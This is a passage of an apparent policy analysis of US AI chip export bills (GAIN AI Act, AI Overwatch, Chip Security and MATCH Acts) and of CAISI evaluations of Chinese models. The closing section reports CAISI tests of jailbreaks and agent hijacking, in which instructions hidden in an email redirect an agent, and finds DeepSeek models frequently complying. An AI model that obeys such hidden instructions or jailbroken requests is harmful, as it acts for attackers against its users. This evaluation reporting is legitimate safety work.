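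Two standalone bills followed. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 31 October, and Banks and Warren introduced the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) a week later. They differed from each other mainly in wording and deadlines, but differed from the September amendment in several important ways:

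| | September amendment | Standalone bills |
|---|---|---|
| Exports that need a licence | To almost any country outside three BIS lists | To buyers based in a country of concern, or with a parent company there |
| Sales that need the certificate | To countries under a full US arms embargo, or that host or plan to host their military or spy bases | To countries on BIS's embargo lists, Hong Kong and Macau |
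| Chips | Any that meet the thresholds | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| Backlog | Left for BIS to define | Documented orders that the seller cannot fill within a normal time |
| Policy of refusing the most powerful chips | Yes, without legal force | No |
| Exemption for trusted American companies | No | Yes |

The exemption would have let a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centres in most of the world without the usual licences. To qualify, a company had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States, guard against smuggling, and cap ownership by investors from countries of concern at 10%. The Senate bill also required BIS to include a preference for chips from factories that help revive American manufacturing.

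Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe would be unlikely to make these changes. The security requirements might have stopped some chips from reaching China, but unlike the Diffusion Framework, the bills did not require companies to protect their AI models from theft. The statement about powerful chips, the closest the September text came to a safety measure, had disappeared.

### A test of scarcity

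Suppose Nvidia makes 100 chips of one model and American companies order 120. Nvidia has a backlog, so it cannot sign the certificate and China gets none. If American companies order only 90, China can get up to 10, as long as BIS grants a licence. If Nvidia makes 150 and American companies order 120, China can get up to 30. Each chip that reaches China is equally dangerous in all these cases, because the chips and the Chinese buyers are the same, but the number China can get depends on how many are left after American orders are filled.

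The rule could also have blocked exports of a weak chip because powerful ones were in short supply. The standalone bills counted American orders for a comparable chip that used a similar production process or supply. Nvidia might therefore have had to hold back H20s that no American buyer wanted because American customers were still waiting for its newest chips.

The newest and most powerful chips tend to sell out first, so the rule would often have kept the chips most useful to a Chinese developer out of China. But once American buyers moved on to the next generation, the older chips could have gone to China in large numbers, even if they were still powerful enough to train a dangerous model.

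The bill's supporters answered that chips were scarce. In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead. Some analysts expected a shortage of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, to last through 2028. Jensen Huang told investors in August 2025 that "everything's sold out", including the older H100 and H200. Americans for Responsible Innovation added that if Nvidia was right that there was no shortage, it could serve every American customer and then sell to China, so the bill would cost it nothing.

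This was a good answer to Nvidia's claim that chips were plentiful, but it does not show that Americans would have received the chips China bought. Statements to investors by companies on both sides were also in tension with their positions on the bill. Nvidia told investors that its chips had sold out but told Washington that foreign sales deprived no American customer. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes executives of Amazon and Microsoft, which both supported the bill, telling investors in October that chips were not their main constraint. Andy Jassy of Amazon said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though it might later become chips. Amy Hood of Microsoft said her company had been short of space or power.

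While American orders exceeded supply, the bill would have nearly banned selling these chips to China, which may be why some people worried about catastrophe supported it. But the restriction would have ended when the shortage did, whether or not AI had become safer.

### The letter and the coalition

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Oren Cass of American Compass sent their joint letter to senators on 9 September 2025. Most of their argument concerned delays for American buyers. They called chips the "jet fuel" that start-ups, universities and laboratories need, and said that backlogs pushed smaller American buyers to the back of the queue. They argued that chips made for China used the same memory and packaging lines as other advanced chips, so selling more of them would make Americans wait longer. They also wrote that the bill would help ensure American leadership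 in AI.

The letter mentions national security and the chips' dual uses, but not biological weapons, AI systems escaping human control, or time for safety research. It reports that smugglers took at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months, and presents even this as evidence that Chinese demand competes with American demand for the same hardware.

The coalition behind the letter included an organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards and one that wants industrial policy, but it did not combine the two rationales in the letter itself. It argued to senators on grounds of competitiveness and security. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) describes the bill's "America first" framing as designed to appeal to the Trump administration. The sponsors spoke in the same terms. Moolenaar called the bill "an America First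 Chip Policy in action", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill aims to protect America's leadership in AI chips*. Warren said it would stop American customers from having to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

Two of the letter's claims fit the bill's text poorly. The letter says the bill placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies, but the September amendment required licences for most countries, though only sales to embargoed countries and countries of concern needed the certificate. The letter also stresses small buyers, as Warren did, but the bill gave start-ups no priority over Microsoft, and the standalone versions barred officials from choosing between American buyers. American Action Forum points out that many American users depend on a few large cloud companies that can afford thousands of AI chips and rent them out. Start-ups might have benefited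 if those companies had more capacity to rent out, but the companies would have been better placed than start-ups to claim the chips.

A second group wrote to congressional leaders that autumn, around the time of President Trump's trade talks with Xi Jinping. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* lists Carson and Cass among the signatories, along with former security officials such as Matt Pottinger, David Feith and Chris McGuire.

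Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also supported the bill, while Meta and Google took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). All three supporters had something to gain:

- **Microsoft and Amazon** are among Nvidia's largest customers and would have had priority over Chinese rivals. They also build data centres abroad, where the trusted-company exemption would have spared them many licence applications. investingLive (2025) reports that the bill's corporate backers, including Anthropic, favoured this clause.
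- **Anthropic** would have had priority for chips over its Chinese competitors.

Of the companies that supported the bill, only Anthropic is known for warning of catastrophe, and it had a commercial motive as well. Its public case for export controls that spring had also rested on the argument that America's dominance in AI depended on keeping its advantage in computing power.

### Objections to the bill

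John Neuffer (2025), who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September that almost no company could honestly sign the certificate. He argued that any American could hold up an export indefinitely by expressing interest in a chip, and that an ordinary production time might count as a backlog because makers produce many chips to order. He also complained that the amendment extended licensing to more than 140 new countries and to chips for gaming consoles, and forced companies to publish confidential prices and customer details.

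The standalone bills met several of these complaints by covering only data-centre chips and counting only documented orders. The Senate version also exempted sellers from publishing customers' names or prices. Sellers still had to certify that they could not reasonably foresee a sale causing a backlog within 12 months. Brookings argues that regulators could easily fault such a forecast in hindsight, when a change in the market looked obvious. The definition of a backlog was also vague, since it depended on the normal time to deliver a chip. If every customer waits a year, a seller could argue that a year is normal and that it has no backlog.

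Brookings also expects a right of first refusal to lower the price of American chips. A Chinese company that knows an American buyer can take the chips at the last moment has less reason to spend time negotiating, and may offer less or buy elsewhere. This would cost Nvidia money and could help Huawei, but it would not worry someone who wants China to have fewer chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the bill, both donate to Brookings, and Brookings disclosed the donations in its article opposing the bill.

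The most direct criticism of the bill's purpose is CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, in which the trade lawyer Thomas Howell calls the bill "protectionism rather than national security". He argues that the original controls kept the most advanced chips from China, whereas this bill would ration weaker ones in favour of American buyers. He adds that there was no shortage, citing Michael Kratsios of the White House, who said in July that America had "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Howell also warns that slower exports would reduce the revenue that pays for American chip research.

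Howell is right that the bill rationed chips by the buyer's nationality rather than by security risk. But he goes too far in saying that the weaker chips posed no security threat and that China could otherwise buy them freely. The administration had treated the H20 as a security concern that April and still required a licence for it.

The bill's second rationale, putting American buyers first, won the support of Microsoft and Amazon, but it also allowed critics to accept security controls in principle and dismiss this one as a favour to chip buyers. Chip sellers would probably have opposed a plain ban just as strongly.

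### Removal from the defence bill

The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October by 77 votes to 20. The House had passed its own version without the Act on 10 September (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025, *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process*). Negotiators therefore had to decide whether to keep it.

The White House opposed the act, and by late September David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to drop it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration was concerned the measure would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. In November White House officials asked members of Congress to reject it. Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December, and reports that week said negotiators had left the measure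 out. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* calls the decision a major win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon.

The bill's sponsors and the administration both claimed to put America first, the sponsors by favoring American chip buyers and the administration by promoting sales of American technology abroad. Appealing to national advantage could not settle which side was right, and the administration had the stronger position in the negotiations.

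The idea of serving Americans first soon returned in the January 2026 rule on the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires sufficient American supply and forbids exporters to divert factory capacity from American customers. It also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia made 200 chips and Americans bought 90, the GAIN AI Act would have allowed up to 110 to go to China, but this rule allows at most 45.

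Banks's office claimed some credit for the January rule, saying in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which announces a follow-up bill, that the rule incorporated the core principles of GAIN. But BIS used those principles to loosen a control, taking a condition that Banks had proposed to restrict chip exports and making it part of the terms for allowing them.

### Nvidia's "doomer" campaign

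Before the GAIN AI Act existed, Nvidia had already questioned the motives of people who supported chip controls. In April 2025 Anthropic published a post defending the Diffusion Framework and describing smugglers who hid chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (Nolan 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*). Anthropic replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company" and that smuggling was well documented.

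In early September, Nvidia brought the word "doomer", a mocking name for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity, into the dispute over the GAIN AI Act. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), Nvidia said the Diffusion Framework had been "based on doomer science fiction, and should not be revived". It accused pundits of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply. On 9 September, the day of the joint letter, The New York Times (2025) reported that Nvidia was portraying the Republican-led proposal as a product of left-wing paranoia. Nvidia had a large financial interest in the dispute, since it stood to make as much as $50 billion from AI chip sales to China over the following year.

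The "doomer" label had some basis when Nvidia applied it to the Diffusion Framework, which cited the danger that AI could help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. It also fitted part of the GAIN coalition, which included Anthropic and Carson's organisation. But it did not describe the bill or the case for it, which concerned orders, backlogs and American leadership. Banks had called the bill an "America First amendment". Whether its supporters were doomers was also irrelevant to whether chips were scarce.

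In October 2025 Sacks made a broader charge against Anthropic, writing on X that it was spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve its own interests. He also blamed the company for state AI laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay on the dangers of AI had prompted the post, called the attack perplexing. Dario Amodei replied in a public statement that Anthropic agreed with much of the administration's AI policy. He added that start-ups were among its most important customers and that the California safety law it had supported exempted smaller developers from the law's main requirements.

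Sacks was talking about state laws, but his suspicion could easily be extended to the GAIN AI Act, since Anthropic would have gained from a rule that gave American companies first claim on chips. Unlike the safety laws, the bill placed no duties on AI developers, so it could not have burdened Anthropic's smaller American competitors with paperwork. Chip sellers would have lost sales, and mostly Chinese companies would have lost access to chips. Anthropic's and Nvidia's commercial motives are a reason to check their factual claims, but do not make those claims false.

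### Whether the label changed votes

Little evidence suggests that it did. The Senate never voted on the GAIN AI Act separately, only on the whole defence bill, which passed 77 to 20. The measure was in a package of amendments that senators treated as noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). But it stayed in the package for a month after Nvidia's attack, despite pressure from Sacks. Senate leaders would probably have removed it if the label had alarmed many of their colleagues.

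Banks and Warren had offered the September amendment by themselves, but in November Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons joined them in sponsoring the standalone Senate bill. The New York Times had reported that Nvidia's campaign shocked Republicans who supported the new limits, so the campaign may have strengthened their resolve.

The label may have had more effect in the House, which passed its defence bill without the measure six days after Nvidia's statement, though the timing is the only evidence for this. The measure's removal in December has simpler explanations. The White House had lobbied against the bill for more than two months, and Nvidia had spent $3.5 million on lobbying by mid-November. Sacks's argument about losing markets to Huawei also gave Republicans a reason to oppose the bill that did not depend on their views about AI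 catastrophe.

Banks and Warren had already left catastrophic risk out of the text they submitted on 2 September, before Nvidia's statement. Nvidia's attack might still have discouraged people from raising the risk afterwards, which no vote would record. The joint letter came after the statement, and its authors may have been trying to avoid the label or simply to persuade a Republican Senate.

Nvidia called supporters of chip controls doomers even though the campaigners had left out catastrophic risk. Without that risk, the campaigners had no public argument for restricting chips once American customers had as many as they needed.

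## Chip tracking and sales bans in the 2026 defence bill

A year after negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill, Congress was close to passing three other chip measures in a new defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of the most powerful chips to China for 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make exporters track AI chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

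On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December Congress had not released the final text, so the details below come from earlier versions and reports of the negotiations.

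### What the bills would restrict

Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025 in response to President Trump's approval of H200 sales earlier that month. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before licensing sales to China of any chip at least as capable as Nvidia's H20. Congress would then have 30 days to block the sale through a joint resolution, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to the way Congress reviews arms sales.

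That power would seldom stop a chip sale the president wanted, because he can veto a joint resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries, and the Senate failed to override any of them. The review would still make chip sales slower and more public.

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the sponsors of the GAIN AI Act, introduced a stricter version in April 2026, which PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act* summarises. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to sell "restricted" chips, the most powerful class, to China and other countries of concern. Existing licences for weaker chips would end, and the department could issue new ones only after sending Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". By July negotiators had shortened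 the ban on chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, from two years to 18 months, according to a news report reposted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the ban will expire in about June 2028.

The administration already bars Blackwell sales to China. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as writing Trump's own ban into law. The bill would mainly stop him from trading that ban away, as he did with the restrictions on the H20 and H200.

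For the weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer would not support a rival's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations, and that the sale would not harm America's technological advantage. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, also lists a condition that exports must not reduce the supply for American customers. This condition keeps the central idea of the GAIN AI Act. A Chinese company with no military ties could meet all of these conditions and still train a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon.

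One clause in the April text would have helped address concerns about catastrophic risk. It would have barred the department from changing the performance thresholds until two years after it delivered the strategy, and then required it to show that the change did not harm national security. BIS did not have to show this when it loosened its limits in January 2026.

The bill would also limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips in data centres abroad. Unlike BIS's November 2026 rule on the same subject, these limits would last until Congress changed them.

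### Machines and allies

The MATCH Act is meant to stop China from avoiding limits on imported chips by making its own. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes two parts of the act. The first bans sales of certain machines to anywhere in China, above all immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Chinese factories can use these machines to make fairly advanced chips by exposing each layer several times. The second part names five Chinese chip companies that would face restrictions by law.

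Most of these lithography machines come from ASML, a Dutch company, so an American ban would achieve little without Dutch cooperation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) gives the government 150 days to negotiate with allies and then requires it to publish regulations. If allies have made no progress by the deadline, the Commerce Department must extend American controls to foreign machines that use American software, technology or components (Office of Rep. Goodlander, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*).

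The sponsors' argument resembles the one American shrimpers made about turtles. American toolmakers already face stricter limits than their foreign competitors. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican sponsor, said that this "puts American companies last" and that the bill would create a level playing field, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The deadlines are also similar, since the MATCH Act would give allies about five months and the WTO's judges faulted the United States for giving Asian countries about four months to adopt its turtle rules.

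Of these bills, this one would probably have the largest long-term effect on China's computing power, because Chinese chip factories depend heavily on imported machines. It would also keep more of the world's AI chips within reach of American tracking rules, which do not cover chips designed by Huawei and made in China.

All three bills became milder as they moved through Congress:

| Bill | Main requirement | How it became milder |
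|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for 18 months, and congressional review of other advanced chips | The ban was originally two years |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips abroad | Exporters could use audits instead of location signals |
| MATCH Act | Limits on chipmaking machines, extended to allies after 150 days | A ban on some etching tools disappeared, and companies could service restricted machines in China with American permission |

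The change on servicing matters a great deal to ASML, which expects to get about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China. Lithography machines need regular parts and repairs, so a complete ban could have idled machines that Chinese factories already own.

### How to find a chip

The Chip Security Act is the measure most directly aimed at smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton's original version (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have required advanced chips to carry location verification within 180 days. The House version, which Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026 as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, allows a year and lets exporters choose between location signals, inspections at the buyer's site, and regular statements from a trusted company that it still has every chip.

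Location verification works by timing a message. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. The number changes every time, so a smuggler cannot replay an old answer.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message has covered at most 2,000 kilometres in both directions, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server:

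*greatest distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

Suppose an exporter sends chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is not in China, because even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from the server. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

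The same 10-millisecond reply to a server in Taipei would not show that a chip was outside China, because Taipei is about 700 kilometres from Shanghai and less than 200 from the Chinese coast. The reply would have to arrive in well under 2 milliseconds, or the exporter would have to use another method, such as an inspection.

A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because smugglers can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond through air, so a special radio link could stretch the 1,000-kilometre limit to 1,500. A slow reply might mean that the chip is in China, or only that the network is busy or the message took an indirect route. A chip that stops replying may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or it may be broken or unplugged. An exporter would have to investigate, and the House text lets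 the Commerce Department require a report when a check fails.

The method also depends on keeping the key secret. A smuggler who extracted it could install it on a computer in Malaysia, which would then respond in place of a chip in China. Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips, so in its first years the system would have to rely on whatever protection the chips already have. The department would study tampering every year for three years and could then require stronger protection.

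Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or what it is computing. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it or a terrorist were using it with a stolen password. The check therefore has to be combined with rules on customers, which is one reason the remote-access clause matters.

### Tracking smugglers and verifying a treaty

People who want an international agreement on AI have another use for this technology. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit their largest training runs, each would want to know where the other kept its chips and whether it was using them within the limit. But the House text covers little of what such an agreement would need:

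| | To catch smugglers | To verify an agreement | In the House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips to track | Exported chips | Large stocks in every member country | Exported data-centre chips, but none in the United States |
| Who gets the data | The exporting government | All members, or a neutral inspector | The US Commerce Department |
| What to measure | Whether chips have reached China | Also how many chips work together, and on what | Location and current user |

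The exemption for chips in the United States is the clearest sign of the bill's purpose. It spares American companies the cost and intrusion of tracking, but it leaves out the country with most of the world's AI computing power. China would be very unlikely to accept an agreement that let American officials track Chinese chips while chips in American data centres went untracked. A 1,000-kilometre circle would also be far too large to show whether 100,000 chips were in one building or spread over ten.

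Under the text, the department need not require a "kill switch" or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The lack of a requirement should reassure foreign buyers, although some treaty designs would benefit from a way to stop a forbidden training run.

Part of the bill could still lead to better verification tools. The department could keep a record of the location and current user of every exported AI chip, which doesn't exist today. Its research on tampering would be just as valuable to treaty inspectors, who would face governments with far more resources than smugglers have. But another law or a treaty would have to put American chips under the same checks.

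Competitiveness also shaped the text. The department would compare American chips with foreign ones every year, and it could waive the requirements if three conditions were all met: tracking placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, it conflicted with national security, and other export powers had not dealt with the problem of untracked foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Officials who simply wanted to help Nvidia would struggle to meet this test. But the test still treats competition from untracked foreign chips, such as Huawei's, as grounds for a waiver, even though that competition does not make a smuggled chip less dangerous.

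### Supporters and opponents

Members of both parties supported these measures from the start. Roll Call reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Banks, Cotton and Ricketts were the leading Republican sponsors in the Senate. Warren co-led the AI Overwatch Act, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, helped introduce the MATCH Act.

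They gave somewhat different reasons. Banks spoke of an arms race whose winner "will determine the future of global military superiority". Warren was more worried about industry and warned that when America exports its technology, China "copies it, and puts us out of business". Cotton wanted America to keep its advantage.

The alliance between industrial strategists and AI safety campaigners outside Congress continued after the GAIN AI Act failed. American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation both endorsed the House version of AI Overwatch. In August American Compass joined two other right-leaning groups, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, in asking House leaders to keep all three measures in the defence bill. They called dominance in AI chips an "imperative" for national and economic security in their letter, which is quoted in *Right-leaning US groups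 push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation used similar language. Its president, Brad Carson, said foreign actors were trying to get the technology they needed "to outpace U.S. innovation" (Rocco, *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*). The group based its endorsement on American leadership and Chinese military use, without mentioning AI catastrophe.

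The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led the opposition. On 3 September it and other trade groups urged congressional leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. Roll Call quotes their warning that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" would do harm. They feared that foreign customers would stop trusting American products and argued that the MATCH Act would damage diplomacy.

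The trust argument deserves more weight than opponents' general warnings about innovation. A foreign government might reasonably hesitate to build its data centres with chips that report to Washington, even if nobody can switch them off remotely. But a buyer who objects to tracking has few alternatives while good chips are scarce. Nvidia weakened the argument on 30 November, when it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. If customers will accept tracking from Nvidia, the law may do little further harm to American sales.

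Others object on security grounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems the chips run. The risk is real, since any software that answers outside messages can have flaws. The House text tries to limit it by directing officials to prioritize cybersecurity when they design stronger mechanisms, and by accepting inspections in place of software.

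Roll Call, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic was the notable exception among AI companies. Anthropic stood to gain if Chinese developers had fewer chips, but so did OpenAI and Google, which belong to the council that fought the bills. Their membership does not prove that either company agreed with the letter. Still, a developer's interest in weaker Chinese rivals does not seem to determine which side it takes, perhaps because some developers also sell cloud services or chips abroad.

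The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, because the bill would let the US government decide what a Dutch company may sell from its own factories. China said such measures would disrupt the world's chip supply. The White House also opposed the three bills in August, according to Chalfant.

### Why they got further than the GAIN AI Act

In November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia made chip smuggling a central issue in American politics. Reports said that a suspected Chinese intelligence operation had targeted Jensen Huang through a personal relationship. Senators later questioned him about his undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over chip smuggling. On 8 November Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation. China called the accusations groundless. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip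 curbs* (2026) noted on 11 November that nobody had established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence or that Nvidia had lost any secrets.

The bills' sponsors responded at once. Warren and Banks issued a joint statement calling for stricter controls, and on 10 November Schumer demanded passage of all three bills. Two weeks later Republicans were talking of a veto-proof majority, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee, expected the pressure on Nvidia to continue under "Chairman Elizabeth Warren" even if his own party lost interest, so opponents could no longer assume that delay would kill the bills.

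Huang, who had returned as chief executive after a brief absence, testified to the committee on 3 December. He admitted that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China but said his company had complied with the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act and accused him of now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

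The testimony cannot explain Scott's decision, because he approved the bills shortly before he opened the hearing. A Reagan Institute survey released the same day also came too late to have won the congressional leaders' support.

The bills entered the Senate's defence package before the scandal, so it does not explain their inclusion. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, had included all three in his main amendment by mid-July, almost four months before Nvidia's board announced its investigation. The sponsors had built support for the bills on the H200 sales, reports of smuggling and fear of China's armed forces.

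But the GAIN AI Act got at least as far in 2025 before it failed in the final negotiations. The White House and the technology industry also opposed the three bills in August 2026, but Nvidia was a much less useful ally by the time the bills reached final negotiations. Scott had never publicly backed them before 3 December, according to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The security case seems to have brought the bills to the negotiations, and the scandal probably helped them survive there.

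The scandal also helped measures that had little to do with it. Location checks might have revealed chips that had moved from Southeast Asia to China, but the MATCH Act concerns lithography machines, which were not at issue at Megaspeed. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, published on 17 November, the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to leave chip rules out of the defence bill. Anger at Nvidia made it harder to argue for leaving out any of the three measures.

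The GAIN AI Act failed even though Microsoft and Amazon supported it. The 2026 bills offered American chip buyers less, and the main technology trade group opposed them. Industry support therefore does not explain the difference in outcome, and Yandle's theory would predict the opposite. The pattern suggests that the White House's opposition outweighed the companies' support in 2025.

There is even less sign that fear of an AI catastrophe moved votes. Scott opened the hearing by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren wants stricter rules for AI at home, and she told the hearing that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". But she immediately set that aside, saying that whatever Americans thought about regulating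 AI, none wanted the Chinese military to use American technology against their country.

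## Safety tests and theft charges against Chinese models

Besides setting policy on chips, the US government has to decide what to do about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials who want to restrict them cite safety tests by a government centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and accusations that Chinese developers copied American models.

### A new name and a new remit

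In 2023 the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test frontier models. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

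Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems. The listed risks did not include loss of human control. In its AI Action Plan a month later, the Trump administration told CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier Chinese models and to assess how widely people use foreign AI and who is ahead internationally. How widely a model is used helps in judging how much harm it could do, but who is ahead is mainly a question about competitiveness.

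Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the name change as a shift from long-term risk towards speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute's core mission as continuing under another name. CAISI's later reports support both readings, since they contain serious tests of dangerous abilities and comparisons of price and popularity.

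### What CAISI measured

The first large evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every one, and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

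CAISI tested how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to obey these instructions. In a test of political bias, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the American models did.

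Lutnick presented the results as a victory, saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But weak safeguards raise catastrophic risk, while weak abilities lower it. A model that complies with every request but is bad at hacking may do less damage than a very capable one that usually refuses.

Later reports were less flattering to the American side on price, and more mixed on safeguards:

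| Report | Chinese model | Abilities and cost | Safeguards or censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind, but cheaper than a similar American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks | None reported |
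| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to build an exploit |
| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models | Did not stop it from attempting attacks |

To estimate how far behind a model is, CAISI (2026) gives each model a single score based on its results on benchmark tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

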